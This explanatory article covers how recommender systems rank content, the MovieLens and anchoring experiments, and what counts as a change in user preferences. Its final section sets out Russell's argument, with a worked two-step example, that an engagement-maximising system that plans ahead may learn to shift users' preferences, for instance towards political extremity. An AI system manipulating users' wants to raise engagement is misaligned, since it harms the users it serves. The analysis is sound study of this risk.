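# How recommender systems affect what people prefer and whether they keep everyday skills

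## How recommender systems work and what they might change in a user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually by predicting how the person will respond to each one. The items may be songs, films, products, posts, jobs or driving routes. Some systems answer a request, such as a hotel search, while others fill a home page before the user has asked for anything. Systems don't always label their output as recommendations. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani point out in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (2023) that a system often only ranks the options or displays some more prominently, and sometimes makes the choice itself, as when a music service starts the next song.

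Recommender systems influence much of what people watch, hear and buy. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both then worked at Netflix, estimated that the company's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of the hours that members streamed. Researchers have asked whether such systems change what people want, and whether people who follow the recommendations become less able to choose, or to do everyday tasks, without help. They cannot answer either question from the services' records alone because of how the systems work.

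### From a catalogue to a short list

Suppose a listener, Nora, presses play on a music service and lets it choose the tracks. She will hear perhaps ten of the millions in the catalogue, and scoring every one carefully each time somebody presses play would take too long. By the 2010s the largest platforms had hundreds of millions of items, too many for a single ranking model to evaluate for each request (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026). Engineers therefore use a quick, rough step called retrieval, or candidate generation, to narrow the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, and a slower, more accurate model scores only those. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's system in these two parts.

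The code that the social network X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed gives a current example. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also searches for posts from elsewhere: one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search picks out the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts with words the user has muted. For each remaining post a model predicts the probability of 15 actions, among them liking, replying, sharing and blocking the author. The system combines the predictions into one number:

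score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

The weights can decide which track plays first. Suppose Nora's service predicts three actions: finishing a track, saving it, and skipping it within ten seconds. For track A the probabilities are 0.7, 0.05 and 0.2, and for track B they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With weights of 1, 3 and −2, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.50, so B plays first. If the company lowers the weight on saving from 3 to 1, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.10, so A plays first. The order changes because the company now values saves less, even though Nora hasn't changed.

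The order of recommendations matters because people look at so few of them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that a typical Netflix member loses interest after perhaps 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles.

Some companies are now merging the steps. Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (*Gryphon-v2*, 2026) replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages at the streaming service Yandex Music with one model, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. That model still proposes candidates before ranking them. *TGR* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes work towards a single model that produces the whole list directly.

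### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering, one of the most widely used ways to predict a person's response, draws on the past responses of many people. An early system, *GroupLens* (1994), predicted how much readers would like articles in online newsgroups, on the principle that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again". A table of three users and four films, with ratings from one to five stars, is enough to show the method.

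| | Heist film | Musical | Space film | Courtroom drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 2 | 5 | ? |

Chloe has not seen the courtroom drama. Her ratings of the other three films each differ from Ana's by one star and from Ben's by three. A simple method weights each of the other users by one divided by that difference, so Ana gets a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 1/3. Ana gave the drama five stars and Ben gave it one, so the system predicts that Chloe would give it their weighted average, (1 × 5 + 1/3 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 4 stars.

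Matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, describes each film and each person by a few numbers and multiplies them to predict ratings. In this example, one number each is enough. If the films have the values 2, −2, 1 and 2, Ana has 1 and Ben has −1, the formula "3 + person × film" reproduces all eight of their ratings. The value that best fits Chloe's three known ratings is 2/3, which gives a predicted rating of about 4.3 for the drama. In a real system, a computer finds such values from the ratings alone, with no description of the films.

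Both calculations treat the question mark as a fixed but unknown quantity. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath call this a strong assumption in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), because what the system shows Chloe may change what she likes.

Collaborative filtering works poorly for items that few people have tried, so it tends to favour what is already popular. Content-based systems compare the items themselves, for instance by genre or artist, so they can recommend a song that came out this morning. Many services combine the two.

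### From ratings to behaviour

The stars in the table are explicit data because Chloe gave them when asked for her opinion. Behavioural signals, or implicit data, are records of what people do anyway, such as clicks, skips, purchases and minutes watched. Engagement is the general term for this measured behaviour, and most companies train their recommender systems to predict or increase it.

Netflix relied on star ratings when it sent out DVDs by post, partly because a rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc. Streaming let the company record every play, the device and time of day, and which recommendations the member passed over. Music services had similar data. A Spotify engineer's post, *Implicit data and collaborative filtering* (2013), described a table of how many times each user had played each track, with no blank cells. Ratings were also less informative than they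 looked. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of rated videos had five stars, since people rated what they loved and didn't rate the rest.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky noted in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that behaviour gives little evidence of what people dislike. If Nora has never played a track, she may hate it or may never have come across it.

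Which behaviour a company counts also matters. YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) that it would rely less on clicks and more on time watched, because a misleading thumbnail can attract clicks to a video that nobody wants to finish. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account of its system. Gamba and colleagues also give a commercial explanation, which is that longer viewing means more advertising. Both reasons could have motivated the change, and the change itself is not evidence for one over the other.

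Explicit data have since returned in a smaller role. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey, shown within a feed of short videos, in which users said how well a video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had picked as matches were matches according to users. A model trained on the survey raised the figure to 63.2%, and in a test on more than 10 million users it also raised total engagement by 5.2%. But users answered only about the video they had just watched, and someone can find each video interesting and still regret the time they spent watching.

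### One round of the feedback loop

A service that learns from its users' behaviour creates a feedback loop, in which its recommendations affect what users do and that behaviour trains the next recommendations.

Suppose Nora likes pop and jazz equally and tends to finish 60% of the tracks she hears in either genre. So far the service has played her ten pop tracks, of which she finished six, and two jazz tracks, of which she finished one. It therefore estimates that she finishes 60% of pop tracks and 50% of jazz tracks, and it fills her next session of ten tracks with pop. She finishes six of them, so both estimates stay the same and the next session is pop again. The jazz estimate is based on only two tracks, and it will stay wrong as long as the service plays her no more jazz.

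The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally playing a track that the model does not rank highly to learn from the listener's response. Fletcher and colleagues observe that this may benefit the listener in the long run even if it makes some sessions worse. The loop also runs across users. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described "a strong positive feedback loop" at Netflix, in which videos that held members' attention were shown to many more members and so were watched even more. Most of the company's statistical models at the time did not account for this loop.

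In this example, Nora's tastes have not changed, but pop has risen from 83% to 91% of her listening history. An analyst who had only that history might well report that her taste had narrowed. The history would look much the same if weeks of pop had actually made her like jazz less.

### Six things a recommendation might change

Telling such cases apart requires identifying what has changed in the user. At least six things might have changed, and evidence of a change in one is often weak evidence of a change in another.

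The most direct effect is on the options a person sees. Nora hears ten tracks out of millions, and a different model would have picked a different ten. Researchers can show this without knowing anything about Nora's mind. They can use the service's logs to compare what it played with what another ordering of the same catalogue would have put first.

Recommendations can also change what a user believes about the options. She may expect to like a song that the service files under "made for you" and assume that everyone knows a song filed under "top hits". Fletcher and colleagues give shopping examples, such as the message that only three items are left. To measure this effect, a researcher would show the same song under different labels to listeners picked at random and ask what they expect of it.

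What people choose is the easiest of the six to observe and among the easiest to misread. Netflix's figure of 80% covers the hours in which the recommender had some influence on the choice, but members might have found many of the same films without it. To show that the system changed their choices, researchers need to compare them with people who did not have it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on X. They switched the feed algorithm on for users who had been reading posts in chronological order, and off for users who already had it. Testing both changes also shows whether turning the algorithm off undoes the effect of turning it on.

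A change in preference is harder to establish. A preference is a person's ranking of options, given what the person knows about them, and it changes only if the ranking changes while the options and information stay the same. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a woman who discovers her new favourite album through a music recommender. Her listening has changed, but she might have loved the album whenever she first heard it, in which case the recommender changed what she came across without changing her taste. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning listeners to two groups and having both rank the same familiar tracks. One group would then use the recommender for some months while the other went without it, and both would rank the tracks again away from the service.

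Recommender systems may also change how well people know their own tastes. Nora could discover through the service that she likes jazz, or she could stop noticing what she likes because she no longer has to choose. Fletcher and colleagues concede that users may not be fully aware of their own preferences. In a small example from the Netflix paper, one author could not tell which of two rankings of the catalogue, both made for him by the company's software, offered him better choices. To test Nora's self-knowledge, researchers could ask her to predict from short descriptions how much she will enjoy unfamiliar tracks, play her the tracks, and compare her errors with those of listeners who pick their own music.

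The last thing that might change is what Nora can do unaided. She may once have been good at choosing an evening's music for friends. Playlists she makes with the service running can't show whether she still is, so a researcher would take the service away, ask her to choose the music, and have the guests judge it without knowing who chose it. Comparing the result with her own earlier performance would show whether she had lost an ability. Comparing it with the results of similar people who had never used such a service would show whether she had become dependent, meaning that she now does worse without the system than they do.

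### Routes and shopping assistants

Navigation apps are recommender systems under this definition, although few people call them that. There are more possible routes between two addresses than any driver could compare, and the app selects a few, ranks them and highlights one. It is a borderline case because it mostly predicts travel time, whereas a music service predicts the user's response. This also makes it valuable to researchers. They can measure which route is shorter, so they can score a driver's performance without the app by a standard that hardly depends on taste, which they can't do for playlists.

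A conversational shopping assistant is a chatbot that takes a request in ordinary language, such as one for a quiet dishwasher under a certain price, and replies with a few products and reasons for buying them. Like a recommender system, it selects and ranks items for a person. The technologies are also converging. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube described adapting Gemini, Google's language model, to recommend videos. A shopping assistant may show fewer options than a page of search results, and it gives reasons for them in prose, so it has more opportunity to change what the shopper believes. Some assistants also make suggestions without being asked. Fletcher and colleagues cite the "Hunches" feature of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which bases its suggestions on people's routines at home. If the software also places the order, the shopper makes no separate choice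 for researchers to observe, so they have to find out in some other way what she would have bought.

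## What counts as a change in preference

A change in preference, or preference shift, is a change in how someone ranks the same options given the same information. Suppose Nora knows pop and jazz well, and in January she would rather listen to pop. If by June she would rather listen to jazz, and she has learned nothing new about either, her preference has shifted. A general loss of enthusiasm is different, because she could enjoy every genre a little less and still rank them in the same order, though music as a whole might have dropped below reading or football.

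The condition about knowledge is hard to meet, because Nora cannot unlearn what she learned from six months of listening. Comparing randomly assigned groups, one with a recommender system and one without, avoids this problem only if both groups end up with the same information about the options.

Several ordinary events look much like a change in preference in a service's records. The simplest is exposure to something new. For example, a music service plays Nora a guitarist she has never heard of, and she listens to his albums all week. She has one more musician to choose from, but she ranks all the others as she did before.

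Better information can reverse a choice without changing the underlying preference. Nora has skipped an album for months because the cover looks dull. Then she reads that her favourite drummer plays on it, and she listens to it that evening. She values the same things in music as before and has only revised her guess about this album. Economists call films and albums experience goods because people learn how much they value them only by trying them, so any ranking of ones they haven't tried is based on guesses.

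Boredom with repetition looks like a change in preference, but it usually passes. Nora, for example, might skip a song she loves after hearing it ten times in two days. Her preference may not have changed, because she may always have preferred hearing the song after a month's break to hearing it an eleventh time in two days. The service logs both as plays of the same song. A researcher can check whether she still skips the song after a month without it. If she does, boredom is a poor explanation.

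Discovering a taste one already had is the hardest of these to distinguish from a real shift. Lankireddy and colleagues raised this case with the example of a woman who finds her new favourite album through a recommender. Researchers could play that album to similar listeners who have had no such music recommended to them. If they enjoy it as much on first hearing, she probably had the taste already. If the only people who enjoy it are those who have spent weeks with similar music, the listening has helped to produce the taste. Even then, someone could object that those weeks taught them to hear what the musicians were doing, which is a kind of information, and the definition does not settle that case.

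### Why choices are weak evidence of wants

Economists often infer preferences from choices. Under this approach, known as revealed preference, a person who picks A when B was available is taken to prefer A to B. Amartya Sen objected that an observer who sees only the choice does not know the reason for it. In one of his examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but is too polite to take the last one. The guest takes nothing when the basket holds one apple and takes an apple when it holds two. Judging by the choices alone, an observer would conclude that the guest preferred nothing to an apple the first time and an apple to nothing the second. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the guest would then know something about the host that makes having tea with them less appealing.

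In both examples, changing the menu changes the choice, while what the person wants stays the same. A recommender system changes the menu at every visit. A member of a film service may also skip a violent film because the children are in the room, or watch a dull one because colleagues are discussing it, and the service's log records neither reason.

People also choose things they would rather not have chosen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes somebody will take it away. They model this conflict mathematically and apply the model to a feed of posts or videos.

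Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. The user goes through items one at a time. An item is worth v on average to the considered self while it is interested, and the time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. Otherwise it loses interest and gets nothing more from the session. It can't always leave, because each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before the considered self can act. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

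A session therefore has two parts. The considered self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then overruns by p/(1 − p) items on average, at a cost of W each. Adding the parts gives:

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The considered self can foresee the overrun. If the expected net value is negative, the user never opens the app.

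With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the considered self's interest for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Content can lengthen a visit from five items to eight in two ways. One raises the visit's value to the user from 5 to 8, and the other lowers it from 5 to 2. A company that records only the length of visits can't distinguish them. If the company keeps raising p, visits get longer until p reaches 5/6, where a ten-item visit is worth nothing to the considered self. Beyond that point the user quits, which would look to the company like a sudden loss of interest by its most engaged user.

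Moreishness isn't always bad for the user. In another of the paper's examples, content that appeals more to the impulsive self (higher p) is also somewhat better for the considered self (higher v), with v rising from 2 towards 2.8 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The net value to the user climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Visits are longest, at about 13.6 items, when p is about 0.9, and those visits are worth nothing to the user. Longer visits are therefore a sign of a happier user until p reaches 0.5, and of a less happy one as p rises from there to about 0.9.

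In these calculations, the user goes from consuming five items to eight and then to none because the content changes, while their preferences stay the same. Preferences also stay the same in a variant of the model that includes boredom. Each further item in a session is worth a constant fraction of the one before, so the considered self wants to leave after a certain number of items but is just as keen at the start of the next visit. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast moreishness with addiction in this respect, because economists' models of addictive substances allow past consumption to change how much a person gets out of the next dose.

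The model is theoretical and uses no data on real users, and it assumes that the considered self's wants are the person's actual preferences. Someone who gave the impulsive self equal standing would count part of the overrun as enjoyment. Which wants should take priority is a question about second-order desires (wants about one's own wants), which belongs with the discussion of autonomy. On either view, preferences remain hard to infer from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a well-meaning third party would face this problem, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders the feed based on the user's past activity. They suggest adding other kinds of data, even in small amounts.

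### Exposure and information on MovieLens

Additional data can include what people believe about an item before they try it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) collected such beliefs for *The Economics of Recommender Systems* in a field experiment on MovieLens, a free website where people rate films and receive recommendations. Because the site is non-commercial and neither shows nor sells films, it has no reason to promote particular titles, and its users have little reason to misreport their opinions.

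For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list in threes. They randomly assigned one film in each three to a group that the site could recommend, one to a group that would appear only in surveys, and one to a control group that the site would neither recommend nor ask about. The three films had almost the same predicted rating for that user, so if the user later watched more films from one group than from another, a difference in taste could not be the reason.

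On each day that a user visited, the site first asked about ten films, showing only their titles and posters. Users who had not seen a film gave the rating they expected to give it and marked on a five-point scale how certain they were. The home page then displayed eight "top picks" from the recommendable group, each with its predicted rating. The surveys included films from both the survey-only and recommendable groups and repeated some at the next visit, so the researchers could compare a user's belief before and after a recommendation. Of the 4,572 people they invited, 1,452 enrolled. The main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. The experiment ran from the end of March to the end of October 2021.

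MovieLens has no direct record of what people watch, so the researchers used two measures of viewing. The looser one counted any film that a user rated during the experiment. The stricter one counted a film only if the user had earlier marked it as unseen or gave a viewing date within the experiment. The table covers the groups of three in which at least one film had appeared in a survey or as a recommendation.

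| Measure | Control films watched | Added by appearing in a survey | Further added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Stricter | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

Exposure accounts for a tenth of the 2-percentage-point increase on the stricter measure and nearly half of the 2.4-point increase on the looser one. The stricter measure is probably the better guide, since asking people about a film may prompt them to rate something they saw years ago.

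Aridor and colleagues found that recommending a film increased viewing more than asking about it in a survey did, and they attribute much of the difference to information. This may overstate the role of information, because some of the extra viewing could come from better-timed exposure. A survey question shows the user a poster for a moment, while a top pick is on the home page just when the user is looking for something to watch.

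The answers about expected ratings are more direct evidence, and they show small effects. On average, recommending a film neither made users more certain about it nor moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction, but it did both among users who had been very unsure. For a user at the top of the uncertainty scale, the estimates imply that certainty rose by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction shrank by about 0.06 stars. These figures may understate the effect, because users who watched the film dropped out of the comparison, and they may be the ones the recommendation persuaded.

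A standard rule for combining two uncertain estimates explains why unsure users should change their expectations most. The new expectation is a weighted average of the person's guess and the prediction, and the weight on the prediction is the variance of the guess divided by the sum of the two variances. Suppose Nora expects to give a film three stars and the site predicts four. If her guess and the prediction both have a variance of 1, she should now expect 3.5 stars. If she knows the director's work and her guess has a variance of only 0.25, she should expect 3.2.

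Recommending a film also raised the probability that a user opened its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, while including it in a survey had no effect. Users who opened the page ended up about 0.19 of a star closer to the site's prediction than those who didn't. But users chose whether to open the page, and those who did may have been more willing to change their minds.

Users' beliefs about films were also correlated with what they watched. Among the survey-only films, users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about three points less likely if they were completely uncertain than if they were sure. Certainty can therefore change a choice on its own. For example, someone who expects four stars from each of two films may pick the one they feel surer about.

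*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, still concludes that information mattered more than exposure, particularly among less experienced consumers. The balance may differ in other settings. A column published by CEPR, a network of economists, describes research on online product recommendations that found the reverse. Recommendations made people more likely to consider a product, but had no further effect on which of the considered products they chose. Perhaps shoppers can judge some products well enough from a picture and a description, but can only guess whether they will like a film until they have seen it.

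A recommendation can change how someone ranks films without changing their preferences. In the framework that Aridor and colleagues use, each film has a fixed value for each user, but the user is unsure what it is. A recommendation changes only the user's estimate of that value. For example, Nora may start to rank a Danish thriller above a comedy because a site predicts that she will love it, but with the same information she would have ranked it first earlier. If she then learns that the site confused her account with someone else's, she has reason to go back to the comedy, whereas she would still want the thriller if her taste had changed.

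Information can nevertheless have effects that spread and last. Users were less uncertain about films similar to ones they had already watched. A person who watches one recommended thriller may therefore feel confident enough to try the next, and then others. After a year, the viewing history would suggest a growing taste for thrillers, even if the person liked them no more than before.

### Ratings displayed beside something already seen

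Information seems a weaker explanation when people have already seen a film and the service shows them a predicted rating before asking for their own. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. Without a prediction, people gave much the same ratings as before. When shown a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original one, they tended to shift their new rating in the same direction. They had seen the films before the study began, so they may have relied on the displayed rating because their memory had faded.

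In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues removed the problem of memory by having people rate things they had just watched or read. They were testing for anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number the person has recently seen. Their first experiment used a little-known situation comedy, and the analysis covers 206 people who had never seen the show before. Everyone watched the same episode and rated it from one to five stars, with half-stars allowed. Most of them also saw a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, but the researchers had made it up and set it at either 1.5 or 4.5.

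The researchers also varied when people saw the number. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards, just before giving their own rating. The researchers told some of those who saw it beforehand that the system was in an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. A control group, which saw no number, gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

| When the number appeared, and how the researchers described the system | Mean rating after seeing 4.5 | Mean rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
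|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, no warning | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode, no warning | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, system still in development | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The gap of 0.70 stars is 0.71 of a standard deviation, which is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. Most of the gap came from people who saw 1.5 beforehand, who rated the episode clearly lower than the control group did. The rise among those who saw 4.5 was too small to distinguish from chance.

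The second experiment, with 197 people, used predictions from a working recommender system. Before watching an episode of a series that was new to them, each person saw the system's actual prediction of their rating, that prediction raised by 1.5 stars, that prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no number. On average, people in the raised group rated the episode 0.40 stars above the actual prediction and people in the lowered group rated it 0.12 stars below, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Seeing the actual prediction made no difference. Ratings averaged 0.13 stars above the prediction among people who saw it and 0.14 above among people who saw no number.

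In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the system could predict their ratings of others. They then rated 40 more, each shown with a predicted rating. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of these predictions by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of distortion, with no sign of a threshold. The correlation between the distortion and a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction from the distortion.

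In a later study, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, the same four researchers assigned ratings to digital songs at random. The ratings affected how much participants were willing to pay, even after allowing for their musical preferences. The Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, where two of the researchers worked, reports that participants were willing to pay 10 to 15% more for each additional star.

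### Enjoyment, the rating scale and inference

These experiments show that a displayed number changes what people report. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the television and joke experiments, goes further, concluding that the number anchors the preference itself. There are other ways to explain the same ratings.

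Seeing the number first might change the experience, since a viewer who expects a poor programme may notice the weak jokes and enjoy it less. A number shown only after the episode can't have this effect, yet the gap was nearly as large in that condition, so the result doesn't require a change in enjoyment. The gap was 0.15 stars larger when the number came first, but with about 30 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.33. The data are therefore compatible with changed enjoyment making a sizeable contribution or none.

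A change in how people use the rating scale fits the timing better. Someone who quite enjoyed an episode has no exact rule for turning that feeling into stars. If three and three and a half stars both seem fair, seeing a 4.5 on the screen may lead them to choose the higher one. On this reading, the viewer likes the programme as much as before and only reports it differently. The smooth effect in the joke experiment is what we would expect if people who were slightly unsure of their rating moved it towards the number on the screen.

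Later work by the same researchers leans toward treating the effect as a change in ratings rather than in preferences. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, describe it as a distortion in people's self-reported ratings, which implies that they hold an undistorted opinion. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an algorithm that adjusts submitted ratings to remove the bias, which makes sense only if the person's opinion has not changed.

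The willingness-to-pay experiments count against the narrowest form of the scale explanation, because money is a different scale with familiar units. A broader form remains possible. People are often unsure how much money a song is worth to them, so seeing a high star rating could raise the amount they offer, just as it raises the rating they give when they are unsure.

People may also treat the displayed number as evidence of quality. This is easiest to see when someone is deciding whether to buy a song. They have to guess how much they will enjoy it on later plays, and a prediction based on their past ratings is relevant to that guess. Similarly, a viewer who found the sitcom episode mildly funny and learns that a system with access to their ratings predicted 4.5 stars may wonder whether they were tired, or whether the humour takes some getting used to.

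If people reason in this way, they should give less weight to a system they have cause to doubt. When Adomavicius and colleagues described the system as being in early development, the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 stars, and they concluded that the effect is not purely numerical. Their first experiment supports this only weakly. The gap was statistically significant without this warning and not significant with it, but this does not show that the two gaps differ. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the difference between them is 0.45 stars with a standard error of about 0.35, which could easily be due to chance.

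Whether such an inference is sound depends on whose opinion the number represents. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) gave participants in a large online experiment access to other people's product ratings. The ratings helped when everyone agreed on which product was better, but not when tastes differed. In the second case, filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations restored the benefit. It is therefore reasonable for a viewer to take a personalised prediction seriously, and a viewer in the sitcom experiment would have been misled only because the researchers had made the number up.

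There is a deeper disagreement about what a preference is. Adomavicius and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already hold. If Nora had no settled opinion of the sitcom until the rating screen appeared, the number helped form her opinion, and there was no earlier ranking for it to shift. On this view, many other things would also help form it, such as the order of the questions or the programme she saw the day before. To judge whether recommender systems change what people want, it matters more whether her opinion lasts once the number has gone than whether the number helped form it.

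The television and joke experiments ended when participants gave their ratings, so they can't show whether their preferences changed. A follow-up could tell participants that the star rating they had seen was invented, wait a week, and then offer them a free evening with either the sitcom or another series they know equally well, with no ratings in view. If the people who had seen 4.5 stars chose the sitcom more often than the control group, a preference shift would be the likeliest explanation, because neither the rating scale nor a belief about quality would easily account for the difference. Studying change over months and years would require even longer experiments.

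The effect on ratings matters even if it disappears within the hour, because a service that learns from ratings stores the number the person entered. In the joke experiment, ratings moved by about a third of the distortion, so a prediction that was one star too high would look only about two-thirds of a star too high when compared with the person's rating. The system would appear more accurate than it was. It would also keep recommending items based on ratings it had influenced, which might reflect a taste the person never had.

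## Whether a system trained on engagement will steer what users want

A service that learns from ratings it has influenced can end up with a distorted picture of its users, even if nobody intended to influence them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks on social media will "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because it can more easily find items that a predictable user will click. His example is politics, where he says that people with extreme views tend to be more predictable.

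The argument has three premises:

- The system selects items to maximise clicks.
- Users who are easier to predict click more.
- The items that users see can change their preferences.

Russell concludes that the system will learn to change users' preferences in whatever direction makes them easier to predict. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum user zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that the systems in use at the time did.

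### Clicks, predictability and influence

Most large services now measure more than clicks, but the argument still holds because it applies to any behaviour that a company trains its system to increase. It may even apply to survey answers, since users whose tastes have changed will answer according to their new tastes.

A system that maximises clicks gains when a user is very likely to click on some kind of item and the system knows which kind. Predictability alone isn't enough, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose one reader clicks on left-wing and right-wing articles with probability 0.5 each, and another clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.9 and right-wing ones with probability 0.1. Given an even mix, both click on half the articles on average. Once the system knows their tastes, it can get 0.9 clicks per article from the second reader by showing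 only left-wing articles, but still only 0.5 from the first. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add that some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them.

A service can also get a more predictable audience without changing anyone's mind. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish changes in a user's interests from changes in who uses the service. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Its average reader would then be more extreme, even though no reader's views had changed.

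The argument requires less than Russell's claim that recommendations can change preferences, because the system would gain from any lasting change in how likely a user is to click. In an example from zdgroff, YouTube introduces a viewer to an unfamiliar channel, and the viewer then watches its other videos. The recommendation may have only exposed the viewer to the channel without changing their preferences, but a system trained on watch time benefits equally in either case. Proof that the system influences behaviour would therefore leave open whether it changes what people want.

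### Two items and two steps

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow unless the system takes later clicks into account. A small example shows why. Users click on item X with probability 0.5 every time they see it. They click on item Y with probability 0.4 the first time and 0.8 afterwards. With two recommendations to make, the system has four options:

| Items shown | Expected clicks, first step | Expected clicks, second step | Total |
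|---|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| X, then Y | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Y, then X | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Y, then Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 expected clicks for X with 0.4 for Y and shows X. At the second step it faces the same comparison and shows X again, for a total of 1.0 expected clicks. A system that plans over both steps shows Y twice, giving up 0.1 expected clicks at the first step to gain 0.3 at the second. Planning systems often give later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward one step away by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Y is then the better choice if 0.4 + 0.8γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, or when γ is above 1/3.

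The table doesn't record why people click on Y more after the first time. The planner would show Y whether it was a composer whose music takes getting used to, a series with a confusing first episode, or propaganda that changes the user's politics.

zdgroff had two reasons to doubt that such planning pays in practice. Random variation in clicks might hide the gains from changing people, and the gains from showing people what they already like might be much larger. The example gives a rough idea of how serious the noise would be. Suppose a company shows X twice to one randomly chosen group and Y twice to another. With about 90 users in each group, the difference of 0.2 clicks would be twice its standard error. If the difference were only 0.002 clicks, the company would need about 900,000 users in each group, which the largest platforms have. Learning from ordinary use is harder, however. The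 system has to keep showing Y despite poor early results, and it has to link the later clicks to Y when users have seen hundreds of other items in between.

The doubt about the size of the gains is more serious. A commenter in the same discussion, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme political content in feeds, one that involves no planning. People click on it, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. To test whether a system plans ahead, reallyeli suggested giving it a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that attracts fewer clicks but polarises those who do click. This resembles the choice between X and Y, and only a system that planned ahead would have a reason to pick the polarising item.

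### Whether deployed systems plan ahead

Many ranking systems do not plan in this sense. The code published by the social network X, for example, scores each post only on the user's predicted responses to that post, with no separate term for what the user will do next month. Planning usually comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions.

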